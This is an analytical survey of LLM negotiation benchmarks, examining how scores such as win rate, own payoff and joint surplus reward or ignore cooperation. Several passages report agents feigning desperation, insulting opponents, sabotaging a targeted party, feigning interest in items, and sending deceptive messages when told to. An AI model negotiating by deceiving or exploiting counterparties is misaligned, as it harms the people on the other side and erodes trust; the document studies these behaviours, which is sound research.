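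seller's share = (1 − δ_b) / (1 − δ_s × δ_b)

where δ_s and δ_b are the fractions of its value that a gain keeps, for the seller and the buyer, after each round of delay. If that fraction is 90% for both Maria and Tom, Maria's share is 53% and the price is €811. If it is only 80% for Tom, her share rises to 71% and the price to €886. Patience is thus a source of bargaining power.

### Winning more often without earning more

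Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, introduced NegotiationArena, a platform with an ultimatum game, a trading game and a price negotiation. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1, so their results describe the models of 2023. Every pair of models played each scenario 60 times in each order. The platform scores models by their average payoff over all games and by their win rate, which excludes ties.

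In the ultimatum scenario, the first player has $100 to share, and the two players can exchange counteroffers for up to eight turns. The first player won between 77% and 100% of the games that didn't end in a tie, depending on the pairing. Claude 2.1 did best in this role, with an average payoff above $60 against every opponent. Talks failed more often when the second player was a GPT model. When talks fail, both players get nothing and the game counts as a tie. The win rate excludes ties, so an agent could fail to reach a deal in nine games out of ten and still have a win rate of 100%.

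Bianchi and colleagues then tested whether a player's manner affects the outcome. The first player was always an ordinary GPT-4. The second was another ordinary GPT-4, a "cunning" one told to insult and humiliate its opponent, or a "desperate" one told to fake desperation and beg. Each pairing played 80 games in each scenario. Feigned desperation raised payoffs by about 20%. In a game with a fixed total, a larger payoff has to come from the other player or from fewer failed talks. The desperate player got it by deception, which the 2020 agenda counts among coercive capabilities.

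The cunning player shows how far win rate and average payoff can diverge. In the ultimatum game, an ordinary second player almost never got more than $50, while the cunning one won 82% of its decided games. Its average payoff was still about $49, close to the ordinary player's, because more of its talks failed. In one of the paper's examples, the cunning player got $65. If it had got that much in every deal, an average of $49 would mean that about a quarter of its talks failed, and the first player would have averaged about $26 instead of about $51. Cunning therefore greatly raises the agent's win rate without earning its own principal any more, while the other principal loses heavily.

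### A trading game with a constant total

Exchanges in the trading game can't create value, because each agent's goal is to maximise its total resources and the score counts every unit the same. One agent starts with 25 units of resource X and 5 of Y, and the other with 5 of X and 25 of Y. Although each has plenty of what the other lacks, they hold 60 units between them before and after any exchange, so one agent's gain is always the other's loss. Failed talks don't reduce the total either, which makes the game more competitive than a price negotiation, in which both sides at least want a deal.

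The scoring also penalises behaviour that might be sensible elsewhere. GPT-4 often cited diversification when offering trades such as 10 units of X for 3 of Y, which counts as a loss of 7 units. Bianchi and colleagues think this may explain why GPT-4, moving second against Claude 2.1, won 76% of the decided games but gained only 1.38 units on average, while Claude 2.1 in the same position won 72% and gained 2.45.

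A different scoring rule would let the total grow. Suppose each agent got two points for every unit of the resource it started with less of and one point for every unit of the other. Both would begin with 35 points, and if they swapped 20 units of X for 20 of Y, both would have 55. Under the published scoring, this swap is a tie because each agent still has 30 units, and the win rate excludes ties. Bianchi and colleagues mention that the platform can also host games in which the total can grow, but none of their three scenarios allows this.

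### Anchoring and other mistakes about price

In the third scenario, a seller with a production cost of 40 and a buyer willing to pay up to 60 haggle for at most ten turns. GPT-4 was the best buyer and paid 41 on average, which gave it 19 of the 20 units of joint surplus. This was easy against some opponents, such as GPT-3.5, which mistakenly treated its cost of 40 as its target price in a fifth of its games in this scenario.

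Bianchi and colleagues ran further games with GPT-4 alone, varying the seller's cost between 20 and 40 and the buyer's limit between 60 and 80. Over 100 games, the rank correlation between the seller's first price and the final price was 0.716. They interpret this as *anchoring*, the human tendency to rely too much on the first number mentioned. Part of the correlation may arise simply because a seller with a higher cost has reason to open and settle higher. GPT-4 also tended to propose the midpoint between the last two offers, even when it could have done better. When the buyer's limit was about ten times the seller's cost, GPT-4 as the buyer answered the opening price with a higher one in 41% of games, compared with 11% for an ordinary buyer.

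These mistakes transfer money from one principal to the other. A model that avoided them would represent its principal better, but the joint surplus would stay the same unless more deals closed. A 2023 model made these mistakes, whereas o3, from 2025, opened high as a seller and still closed nearly all its deals.

### Closing the right deals

Deng and colleagues chose a more useful score for measuring joint welfare. They had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, also a 2023 model, haggle over an item. The seller's cost *c* and the buyer's value *v* each took ten values from $1,000 to $1,900. The agents negotiated ten times for each of the 100 combinations, and neither knew the other's limit. The main score is *gains from trade*, or joint surplus. It is *v* − *c* if they trade and zero if they don't, so a sale counts as a loss when the item costs the seller more than it is worth to the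 buyer. Deng and colleagues add up the gains from all the negotiations and divide by the largest total possible.

The agents traded in 91.8% of cases where the buyer valued the item more than the seller did, and in about 5% of cases where the buyer valued it less. They captured 92.7% of the possible gains. The mistaken sales were most frequent when the seller valued the item only slightly more than the buyer did, so they caused little loss.

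Price has no effect on this score. Deng and colleagues report it separately as a *price bias*,

price bias = (*p* − *c*) / (*v* − *c*) − 1/2

where *p* is the price. For the piano, the bias is 0 at €800 and 0.30 at €920. In the experiment the average bias was about 0.087, so neither role had much of an advantage.

The agents were told to be aggressive and get the best possible price, and this sometimes lost them a deal. In one conversation, a seller with a cost of $1,000 turned down $1,050 and asked for $1,200. The buyer, who could pay no more than $1,100, walked away. The score records the loss of the whole $100 surplus.

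A second set of experiments varied the agents' patience and information, two sources of bargaining power. When both agents knew each other's limits and were told to close quickly, the seller, who made the first offer, took about 78% of the surplus. When they were told to be patient, the seller took about 63%, closer to an equal split, as Rubinstein's formula predicts for two equally patient players. When both were told to close quickly but only the buyer knew the other side's limit, the seller's advantage disappeared. If a benchmark reported only the seller's profit, readers would mistake these effects of patience and information for skill.

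This score ignores delay, although the theory behind the game assumes that delay makes a deal worth less. This omission matters more now that models nearly always agree, as they did in Liang and Xu's supply-chain talks, where delay destroyed far more value than failed talks did.

Harmful deals matter as much as missed ones. In an appendix, Bianchi and colleagues describe a version of their price negotiation in which the seller's cost is 60 and the buyer's limit is 40. No price suits both, and every sale destroys 20 units of value. The models traded anyway, at prices above the buyer's limit. Bianchi and colleagues call GPT-4 the hardest seller in this setting because buyers found it so difficult to avoid overpaying, but a buyer could have avoided it by walking away. Later models still make harmful deals, though less often, including some of GPT-4.1's sales to o3.

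### Efficiency and fairness as separate scores

GLEE gives agents full marks for walking away from such a deal. The benchmark, by Shapira and colleagues, has three families of games. In one, two players split a sum that can shrink with delay. In another, they haggle over a price. In the third, a seller who knows a product's quality tries to persuade a buyer to buy it at a fixed price. The 1,320 configurations differ in how long the players have, what they know about each other and whether they can write free text. Thirteen models from 2024 and early 2025 played them, and 3,405 people played further games against models.

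Shapira and colleagues score each player's own gain, the efficiency of the outcome and its fairness. In price negotiations, efficiency is 1 if the parties trade at a price within both their limits, or if they don't trade and the seller values the product at least as much as the buyer does. Otherwise it is 0. By this measure, a piano sale at €1,050 scores 0 because it leaves Tom worse off than no sale would. The same sale would get the full score under Deng and colleagues' measure, which ignores the price.

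The fairness scores are harder to defend. When the players split a sum, fairness is

fairness = 1 − 4 × (share − 1/2)²

so an equal split scores 1 and taking everything scores 0. For price negotiations, the formula divides the distance from the midpoint price by a general price scale instead of the surplus. Suppose the scale is $100, the seller's value is $80 and the buyer's is $100. At a price of $100 the seller takes the entire surplus, and fairness is still 0.96. Failed talks score 1 in both families, because neither side gains anything. Shapira and colleagues point out that no deal is also the least efficient outcome when they split a sum, and this is a good reason never to read the fairness score alone.

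The rules strongly affected joint gain in these results. In open-ended price negotiations without free text, efficiency was about 12 percentage points higher when the players knew each other's valuations. In the persuasion games, the share of good products that buyers bought was 9 to 19 points lower with free text than with a simple yes-or-no message, and buyers also bought more of the bad products. Shapira and colleagues suspect that free text adds noise where a seller could build trust by being consistently honest. This doesn't fit well with the guess in the 2020 agenda that cheap talk favours cooperation, although the comparison is between two kinds of cheap talk, not between talk and silence.

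No model was best overall on any measure, and each model's results depended heavily on its opponent. People did either better than all the models or worse than all of them, depending on the game and the role. A single ranking by each player's own gain would have hidden most of these differences.

### Weak buyers and strong sellers

One-sided scores are easier to justify when one side is at a disadvantage. In *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs*, Xia, He and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark with Amazon price histories and found that models did much worse as buyers than as sellers. Larger models were not reliably better buyers. Bianchi and colleagues had found that buyers did better, with most sales below the midpoint price, so which side is at a disadvantage seems to depend on the set-up.

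To strengthen buyers, Xia and colleagues developed OG-Narrator, in which a program with fixed rules sets the offer price and a language model writes the accompanying message. The buyers' agreement rate rose from 26.67% to 88.88%, and their profits grew tenfold. If the profit figure counts failed talks as zero, the additional deals explain a factor of about 3.3, and the remaining factor of three must come from higher profit per deal. The additional deals probably helped sellers too, but some of the higher profit per deal probably came at their expense.

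Later work has broadened the buyer's score beyond profit. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) presents a metric that also covers a buyer's priorities about what to acquire, but lists its neglect of sellers' aims as a limitation. Researchers have also begun to use sellers' profits as a training target, as in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026).

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and four language models bargain when one side has more power. The parties haggle over a house, with and without background on the market, and in six scenarios with different balances of power. In one scenario, the buyer has young children, a small flat, an impatient wife and no other house in view. The researchers measure when each side concedes and how rigidly it holds to its offers, and also look at the value of the final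 deal.

People adapted to their situation and to the other side. The models tended to fix on one end of the range of possible prices, whatever their leverage, and occasionally used deception. GPT-4o-mini kept returning to $225,000 in every scenario. The weak buyer's instructions give $225,000 as the target price and $235,000 as the limit, while the buyer's lack of alternatives appears only in the story, so a model that gives the numbers more weight than the story is arguably following its instructions.

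Shah and colleagues regard the models' failure to adapt as a fundamental limitation, and it is one for a company that wants an agent to sell houses. But if the seller's agent notices that the family is desperate, the joint surplus stays the same and the family does worse. A test that rewards agents for using leverage measures bargaining power almost by definition.

The study's claim that better models don't negotiate better has not held up as a general rule. Liang and Xu compared nine models and concluded that capability determines how much value the parties create. Their contracts set a quantity as well as a payment, so the parties could create more value than in a house sale.

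### Language models against other negotiating programs

Programs that negotiate are much older than language models. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, November 2026) compared such programs with language models in a simulated freight market. Each shipper haggled with every carrier at once, and a matching procedure then paired them off using the agreed prices. The main tournament had nine kinds of program, including ones that followed hand-written rules, ones that calculated the best next offer and ones that learned from examples or by reinforcement. They played 400 rounds in a balanced market and 432 in each of two markets with a shortage on one side.

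The score for a carrier is its margin, the agreed rate minus the reference price of the route. The score for a shipper is its profit, the sale price of the goods minus their cost and the rate. Added together, these give

joint surplus = sale price − cost of goods − reference price

The rate cancels out when the two sides' gains are added together, so each shipment is a fixed-sum negotiation. The market gains overall only if more worthwhile shipments take place, and neither score measures that directly.

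Competition changed the results a good deal. A carrier program that had learned by bargaining with one opponent at a time found a match in 62% of rounds in the balanced market but only 16% when shippers were scarce. Its training had not taught it that a shipper might prefer a rival. When carriers were scarce, the state of the market mattered more than how the shipper programs bargained, and none of the 36 comparisons between them showed a significant difference in profit.

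Nine language models played in a smaller version of this market, each for 40 rounds as a carrier and 40 as a shipper, alongside three of the other programs. Against the two strongest programs, the language models lost 32 of 36 comparisons, and the other four were inconclusive. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest average profit of any shipper, $1,264, but its lead was not statistically significant. All nine are open-weight models from 2024 and early 2025 with at most 72 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform. The paper discloses that its authors work for a company that develops automated freight negotiation.

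An unmatched carrier scores zero, so a model that rarely makes a deal can outrank one that makes deals at a loss. Llama 3.1 8B found a match in every round as a carrier, with an average margin of −$113. The 70B version of DeepSeek-R1 ranked higher by margin, at −$0.40, although it hit a 90-second time limit on nearly every call and found a match in about 3% of rounds. But the three fixed shipper programs typically made more than $1,100 per round, so each deal Llama closed at a loss probably created around $1,000 for the two sides combined. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues note the distortion in the carrier scores but don't calculate the loss to shippers.

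How a score treats failed talks therefore matters a great deal in these games, since a deal is the only way to create value.

| Score | Both could gain, but talks fail | No price suits both, and they walk away | Agent gets a better price for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate (Bianchi and colleagues) | Left out | Left out | Rises if the agent comes out ahead |
| Average payoff (Bianchi and colleagues) | Zero | Zero, which beats a loss | Rises |
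| Gains from trade (Deng and colleagues) | Falls | No penalty | No effect |
| Efficiency in price negotiations (Shapira and colleagues) | Zero | Full marks | No effect within both limits |
| Fairness in price negotiations (Shapira and colleagues) | Full marks | Full marks | Falls with distance from the midpoint |
| Margin or profit (de Avila-Armenta and colleagues) | Zero | Zero, which beats a loss | Rises |

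### What the researchers set out to do

Few of these studies state joint welfare as an aim. Bianchi and colleagues wanted to learn how language models negotiate, and hoped to make agents "more reliable and useful for human users". Deng and colleagues proposed a test of strategic capability as a first step towards agents that can negotiate prices in online markets. They chose an efficiency measure because economists use it to judge trade. Xia and colleagues wanted to measure bargaining ability and improve buyer agents. Shah and colleagues looked for the limits of current models, and de Avila-Armenta and colleagues looked for weaknesses that would matter once such agents compete in a market.

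Shapira and colleagues come closest to the 2020 agenda. They mainly aimed to standardise research on economic games in natural language, but they also ask whether models tend to reach efficient and fair outcomes, and they call for careful design of the markets in which such agents will operate. They don't claim to make agents more cooperative. In *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026), other researchers use data from the GLEE games to study how releasing new models could affect a regulated market, and they acknowledge that Shapira and colleagues didn't collect the data for that purpose.

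None of these studies has a stated aim that requires advancing cooperation, so it would be unfair to fault them for not doing so. A developer who cites a higher win rate or profit from one of these games as progress in cooperative AI is claiming something the benchmark's creators did not, and would have to show separately that agents closed more of the beneficial deals or refused more of the harmful ones.

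## Arenas in which a deal can enlarge the total

When a negotiation covers several issues, an agent can get more for its principal without leaving the other side with less. To do so, it has to find out what the other side cares about, which that side may be hiding, and then propose a trade. A multi-issue test can therefore measure this skill, while a test over a single price cannot. Some multi-issue tests still rank agents by how much they get for their own side, or by who wins.

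### What makes a trade worthwhile

In the trading game on the NegotiationArena platform, no exchange creates value, because every unit of every resource counts the same. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people, language models and statistical programs bargain over coloured chips. Each player has its own private values for the chips, so an exchange can benefit both sides.

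*Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) presents a more general test built on the same principle. Each game has a setting, such as a landlord and a tenant negotiating a lease, and one or two issues, such as the monthly rent. Each agent receives a payoff table that lists the possible terms for every issue, the points each term is worth to that agent, and how much the issue counts toward its total. It never sees the other agent's table. The agents take turns, and each writes itself a private note before every public message. Unless they agree on every issue, both get zero.

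The games combine two types of issue, which Davidson and colleagues explain with the example of sharing a pizza. If Alice and Bob are both hungry, each slice Alice takes leaves one fewer for Bob, so the number of slices is a *distributive* issue. If both like cheese, the amount of cheese is a *compatible* issue, and they only have to discover that they want the same thing. An agent that assumes a conflict may give up something both sides would have liked.

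Davidson and colleagues call a game *integrative* if the two sides weight the issues differently, so that both can gain from a trade. They say they are interested in both an agent's own payoff and the combined payoff, citing the 2020 agenda's point about how common shared interests are.

### Models from 2023 mostly missed the trades

Davidson and colleagues first had each model negotiate with itself ten times over a single distributive issue, and dropped any model that never reached a deal. This excluded Meta's Llama 2 models. Six other models played the full set of games. Most had at least 25 runs, but GPT-4 had just over 15 because it was expensive.

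Payoffs run from 0 to 1. In self-play, an even split of every distributive issue gives each side 0.5 on average, so a higher figure means the agents found some joint gain. The table shows the results for one compatible issue and for two distributive issues with different weights.

| Model (self-play) | Compatible issue: agreement rate | Compatible issue: payoff per deal | Two issues to trade: agreement rate | Two issues to trade: payoff per deal |
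|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 58% | 0.99 | 5% | 0.52 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69% | 0.78 | 35% | 0.55 |
| Claude 2 | 75% | 0.61 | 68% | 0.53 |
| Command | 60% | 0.78 | 35% | 0.56 |
| Command-light | 35% | 0.82 | 30% | 0.45 |
| Chat-bison | 46% | 0.92 | 19% | 0.52 |

GPT-4 got almost everything available from each deal it closed when the agents only had to notice a shared interest, but no model averaged more than 0.56 per deal when they had to trade. Claude 2 produced the largest joint gain in the trading game because it closed twice as many deals as its nearest rivals, although its deals were hardly better than an even split.

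The low agreement rates partly reflect the test's rules, not just bad bargaining. Davidson and colleagues counted a deal only if the two agents' private records of it matched, so a misunderstanding over the terms counted as a failure. They also stopped every game after ten rounds. GPT-4's self-play games lasted 9.6 rounds on average, which suggests it often ran out of rounds. Later models rarely have this problem, as Liang and Xu's supply-chain negotiations show.

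Most models closed more deals in cross-play than against copies of themselves. GPT-4's agreement rate rose from 28% to 42%. Davidson and colleagues name GPT-3.5 as the strongest negotiator because it led in almost every category. Part of its lead came from taking more of a fixed sum. When the only issue was distributive, it got 0.61 per deal, leaving 0.39 for its opponents. In the two-issue games with room for joint gains, GPT-4 did about as well per deal as GPT-3.5 (0.62 and 0.61) but closed only 33% of its negotiations, compared with GPT-3.5's 43%.

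The self-play results therefore measure joint gain, while the cross-play ranking is based mainly on each model's own payoff. Davidson and colleagues published the transcripts and the results of each pairing, so anyone can add the two sides' payoffs and rank the models by joint gain. They warn, however, that malicious actors might use their framework "to only select for negotiation ability".

### Thinking about what the others want

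Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, tested a harder version of the same task, with six parties and five issues. They adapted it from an exercise used to teach negotiation. A company wants to build something, such as an airport, and needs a funder's consent. Of the other four parties, some stand to benefit, some, such as environmentalists, want restrictions, and some oppose the project. Each issue has three to five options, which makes 720 possible deals.

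Each party has a secret score of up to 100 for every deal and a minimum score, its reservation value. A deal passes if at least five of the six parties, including the company and the funder, get more than their minimum. In the basic game, 55 deals pass and 12 satisfy all six parties. The parties speak four times each, in random order, and the company then proposes the final deal.

In this basic version of the game, Abdelnabi and colleagues told every agent to compromise, to try to accommodate the others, and to treat any deal above its own minimum as better than none. Because these instructions already make the agents inclined to cooperate, the game mainly tests their capability.

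GPT-4's success depended heavily on how the instructions structured its private reasoning. In the best version, each agent inferred the other parties' preferences, chose a deal and planned its next move, and the final deal passed in 81% of games. Without the step of inferring preferences, the success rate fell to 60%. When agents kept that step but also calculated their own scores for all the earlier proposals, the rate was 45%. A further step, in which agents drew up several candidate deals before choosing one, reduced it to 15%.

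Abdelnabi and colleagues observed that agents that drew up candidate deals tended to pick the ones that scored higher for themselves. Calculating past scores may have had a similar effect by drawing the agent's attention to its own side, although the paper doesn't test this. In the successful games, the company's proposals became worse for the company over time and better for the group.

Each version ran only 20 times, so a single game changes the success rate by five percentage points. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* also cites a later reproduction of the benchmark to warn that results can change with the model and configuration. The difference between 81% and 15% is too large to be chance, but the exact ranking of the prompts may not hold for other models.

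Abdelnabi and colleagues treated disclosure as a fault in their benchmark. They told the agents not to reveal their scores, because confidentiality matters in real negotiations, and measured how often the agents revealed them anyway. Llama 2 70B mentioned its scores or its minimum in 22% of its public messages and still had the second-highest success rate, 76%, though this doesn't show that disclosure helped. Openness about priorities is one way to find a trade, so there is less reason to penalise it in a test of joint gain than in a test of bargaining power.

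### Agreements that leave somebody worse off

The main score in this benchmark is the share of games in which the final deal passes. It doesn't favour any one party's payoff, but it doesn't quite measure joint gain either. GPT-4's deals passed in 81% of games but satisfied all six parties in only 33%. So in almost half of the games, the group adopted a deal that left one party with no more than its minimum, and usually worse off than with no deal. Such a deal may still have a large joint surplus, but if it leaves a party below its minimum, it is not a Pareto improvement over walking away.

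Requiring unanimity would also change the ranking of models. Llama 3 70B ranked fourth on the headline score (60%) but second on the share of games that ended in a deal satisfying everyone (21%). Gemini Pro reached a passing deal in 45% of games but never one that satisfied all six parties. How often a deal leaves some party unsatisfied depends on the game as well. In a new game that Abdelnabi and colleagues designed, 34 possible deals satisfied everyone, and GPT-4 reached one of them 81% of the time.

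A passing deal counts the same whether the parties get one point more than their minimums or twenty. But for each proposal, Abdelnabi and colleagues also record the proposer's score and the average score of all six parties. They planned to release the logs, which could be used to rank models by joint surplus or by any single party's gains.

The researchers then made some of the agents less cooperative, without telling the others. A *greedy* agent tried to get as much as possible for itself but still wanted a deal. A *saboteur* tried to prevent a deal or, if one seemed likely anyway, to get the highest score for itself. Its instructions were to isolate one party by pushing for deals that party would oppose but others might support. The researchers named the victim in one version and let the saboteur choose in the other.

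| Uncooperative agent | Deal passes | Deal satisfies all six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 33% |
| One greedy party that wants restrictions | 57% | 30% |
| Greedy company | 27% | 9% |
| Two greedy parties that stand to benefit | 65% | 15% |
| Saboteur that chooses its victim | 63% | not applicable |
| Saboteur with a named victim | 58% | not applicable |

A greedy agent did the most damage when it played the company, because the company makes the final proposal. When another party was greedy, the final deal sometimes gave that party too much at the expense of the company or the other parties. The compromising agents could not tell that its demands were inflated, so they conceded. A benchmark that ranked agents by their own scores in the deals that passed could rate greedy agents as skilled. The success rate penalizes greed, because fewer deals passed when an agent was greedy.

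The figures for the saboteur probably overstate its effect on agreement. In those games, a deal had to satisfy all five of the other parties, whereas in the basic game it can leave out any one party except the company and the funder. Some deals that would have passed in the basic game therefore failed because of the stricter rule.

Its effect on the victim is clearer. When the saboteur was told whom to target, that party got a lower score in the final deal. The attack worked best when the saboteur's preferences matched those of the company and the funder, since the three then formed a powerful coalition. When the saboteur chose its own victim, it often made proposals so far from the majority view that the others ignored it. Two-party games cannot reveal this harm, in which some parties cooperate at another's expense. It is similar to the agenda's concern about collusion, except that here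 the victim takes part in the negotiation.

### When one agent is more capable

Abdelnabi and colleagues also mixed stronger and weaker models. Using a weaker model for some parties reduced the joint gain and could also lower those parties' own scores. When GPT-3.5 played the company and GPT-4 played everyone else, deals passed in 50% of games and every party did worse. When GPT-3.5 represented the parties that stood to benefit, deals passed in 62% of games, and those parties could score lower than GPT-4 had in the same roles.

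Zhang and colleagues studied such differences in capability on a much larger scale, with more than 5,000 games, over 30 models and up to ten agents at a time. The agents divided items, negotiated treaties or decided how to spend a shared budget. According to the abstract, play turns from fair to exploitative at a capability level within the range of current frontier models. Treaty bargaining was more stable under unequal capability than the other two games, so a benchmark's choice of game affects how exploitative a strong model appears. The study measures both joint efficiency and how much stronger agents extract from weaker ones, so its results can be used to rank models on either.

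### Separate scores for creating and claiming

In their negotiation competition, Vaccaro and colleagues recorded these two quantities for every agent. The first version of their paper covers about 120,000 negotiations. The version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan, where several of the authors work.

In the final round, agents haggled over a chair and negotiated a lease and a job offer. Entrants could practise on a lease negotiation beforehand but not on the job offer, so prompts written too closely around the practice games were at a disadvantage.

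Each agent negotiated with every other agent, so all of them faced practically the same field. The organisers can therefore credit an agent whose deals are worth more on average. A single result wouldn't be enough, because a deal's total value depends on both agents and doesn't show which of them found the trade. In simulations, 100 to 200 negotiations per agent were typically enough to produce the same winner at least 95% of the time.

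The benefits of warmth and dominance depend on whether one counts failed talks. The table gives the results for the lease and job negotiations.

| Outcome | Warmer instructions | More dominant instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deal | Higher | No significant effect |
| Value created, all negotiations | Higher | No significant effect |
| Value created, completed deals only | No significant effect | Lower |
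| Own points, all negotiations | Higher | No significant effect |
| Own points, completed deals only | Lower | Higher |

Warm agents' deals were no larger than other agents' deals, so the result gives little evidence about whether warmth helps agents find trades. A benchmark that averaged each agent's own points would favour dominance if it counted only completed deals, and warmth if it also counted failed talks. In the transcripts, warm agents expressed more gratitude and more often presented their ideas as possibilities. Dominant agents hedged less and asked more direct questions, which may have helped them learn what the other side would accept.

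Neither trait made the deals themselves more valuable. The overall winner's instructions may have, since that agent ranked near the top for value created. The instructions told it to work out its own priorities before talking, estimate the other side's, and compare several strategies. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations, among the highest rates in the field. But this was a single agent with long instructions, so the competition cannot show which part of them mattered.

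According to the Program on Negotiation, a research centre at Harvard, entrants had to maximise value claimed, value created and the counterpart's satisfaction. Vaccaro and colleagues write that their rankings balanced value claimed against the counterpart's satisfaction, and that the winner had the best combined performance on all three measures. There was also a prize for value claimed alone, as a winner's account published by the negotiation-software company Pactum confirms.

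The overall ranking therefore takes the other side into account, but partly through its satisfaction with the negotiation. Satisfaction is a poor substitute for gain, because a friendly agent can leave its counterpart pleased with a bad deal. The counterparts in the main competition were also language models, which filled in a questionnaire designed for people. Their ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.54, so they carry some information about human reactions. Since the organisers recorded the value created in every negotiation, they could rank agents by joint gain alone without rerunning the negotiations.

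### Which model would a principal choose?

A win rate gives equal weight to every opponent in the test. Smithline and colleagues study how models divide a set of items that each side values differently, and they treat the choice of a model as a move in a larger game, which they call a *meta-game*. They estimate the payoffs of this game from test negotiations and then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no principal would gain by switching to another model.

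An equilibrium thus predicts which models self-interested principals would use. Unlike a win rate, it accounts for how much they would earn, but it doesn't show that the result is good for them. In the Negotiator's Dilemma, each principal would choose a model that claims value, although both would do better with models that negotiate openly. This is why the study's separate measures of welfare and envy-freeness are useful. The meta-game is based on each side's own payoff, but the same estimates also give the joint payoff for every pair of models.

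### Alliances in a race with one winner

An arena can require a lot of cooperation and still have no joint gain to measure. In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), four players fight over a map in a game based on the board game *Risk*. Each player's secret objective is to control two diagonally opposite regions, and the first to succeed wins. On each turn, a player may open one private conversation with an opponent. The two can agree not to attack each other, share information or promise troops, but their promises aren't binding.

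In each of 82 games, a person played against three language-model agents. O'Neill and colleagues then ran agent-only games from the same starting positions, using six models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The people won 41.5% of their games, compared with 22.0% for the average agent and 44.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

People bargained harder than the agents. They accepted 56.3% of their deals without a counteroffer, compared with 67.6% for the average agent and 79.8% for Gemini. The difference from the average agent is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057), but the difference from Gemini clearly is. People also closed fewer of their negotiations than the average agent, which closed 94.0%. The paper gives the human figure as 83.5% in its results and 73.5% in its introduction. People made about six promises of troops per 100 deals, compared with 38 for the agents.

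According to the abstract, people are significantly less reliable partners than the agents, but the results only partly support this. People kept 65.4% of their agreements and the average agent kept 70.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only Gemini, at 77.7%, was significantly more reliable than the human players.

Further experiments show that the score rewards negotiating for one's own advantage. From 162 starting positions, an ordinary agent won 22.2% of its games, compared with 12.3% when it could not negotiate. When told to propose deals that favoured itself, it won 30.9% and closed as many deals as before. Instructions to seek more support from opponents produced the same win rate. When told to deceive if necessary, it won 32.7%, and the share of negotiations in which it sent a deceptive message rose from 21% to 83%.

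O'Neill and colleagues present these changes as improvements in performance, which they are for the agent's own side. They also describe the deception as a safety problem, because the game led models to do things they would refuse to do if asked directly. The higher win rates do not increase joint welfare, because a game has at most one winner and a better chance for one player means a worse chance for the others. Two allies may both improve their positions through the negotiating action, which the agents' rules call "Collude", but only at the expense of the other two players.

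The main results are win rates and an estimate of each player's strength based on the order in which players finish. Neither can be turned into a joint score, because the players' wins add up to the same total whether they cooperate well or badly. The game data could support other measures, such as how often an agent keeps its word, and O'Neill and colleagues plan to release it for the games without people.

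Truly measuring joint gain would require a different rule for winning. The map's four main regions form only two diagonal pairs, so two players with different objectives could both achieve them. If the rules let them win together, an alliance could benefit both without either taking from the other, although the remaining two players would still lose.

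## Training a model on its own side's score

Measuring a skill in an arena does not promote it as long as nobody trains a model to raise the score. The benchmark may also protect people, because its results can show a principal that its agent gives too much away, or show how much a strong agent takes from a weak one. But a model rewarded for its own side's result will learn whatever improves that result, and taking more from the other side is often the easiest way. Researchers have been training negotiators like this since before the current language models existed.

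### Books, hats and feigned interest

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had pairs of people divide books, hats and balls by text chat. The items were worth 10 points in total to each player, but the players valued them differently and could not see each other's values. The researchers trained a small neural network on 5,808 of these conversations to imitate people. It wrote fluent messages but compromised too readily.

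They then improved it "against the evaluation metric". The network negotiated with a fixed copy of the imitator, and each update made it more likely to send messages that had led to a high score for its own side. They also tried a planning method in which the agent drafted ten messages before each turn, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the one with the highest expected score. The table adds up the two sides' average scores, with failed talks counted as zero.

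| Agent | Partner | Agent's score | Partner's score | Joint score | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | Imitator | 5.4 | 5.5 | 10.9 | 87.9% |
| Reward training and planning | Imitator | 8.3 | 4.2 | 12.5 | 94.4% |
| Imitator | People | 4.7 | 5.8 | 10.5 | 76.5% |
| Reward training only | People | 4.3 | 5.0 | 9.3 | 67.3% |
| Planning only | People | 5.2 | 5.4 | 10.6 | 72.1% |
| Reward training and planning | People | 4.6 | 4.2 | 8.8 | 57.2% |

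The fully trained agent raised the joint score against the partner it had practised on, although the partner lost 1.3 points. The joint score fell by 1.7 when the agent negotiated with people. The deals people accepted were worth 15.1 points to the two sides together, compared with 13.8 for the imitator's deals, but many people walked away. Lewis and colleagues observe that people often preferred nothing to giving in to an uncompromising opponent. The agent tended to repeat the same demand in new words, which had worked on the imitator.

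The agent scored 4.6 to its human partners' 4.2, but the imitator had scored 4.7. A benchmark that compared only the two sides' scores would have recorded an improvement, although neither side had gained anything.

The paper is best known for its conclusion that its agents learned to deceive without anyone designing them to. Lewis and colleagues found "numerous cases" in which an agent feigned interest in an item worthless to it so that it could concede the item later, but they don't say how often this happened. In their example, only the two hats have any value to the agent. It first asks for the hats and all four books, then gives up the books and gets its full 10 points, while the human gets 6. No other division has a higher combined score. The agent never says anything false, since it only asks for books it doesn't need. The human comes closer to lying, by claiming that the ball is worth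 nothing to them when it is worth 2 points.

### A critic for one side

In *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback*, Fu, Khot and colleagues (2023) improved negotiators without changing the models. Two models haggled over a balloon, with the seller opening at $20 and the buyer at $10. A critic, another copy of one player's model, then read the conversation and gave that player three suggestions for getting a better price. The player tried again with the advice and the earlier conversations in its prompt. Its opponent, always GPT-3.5, saw neither the advice nor the earlier conversations.

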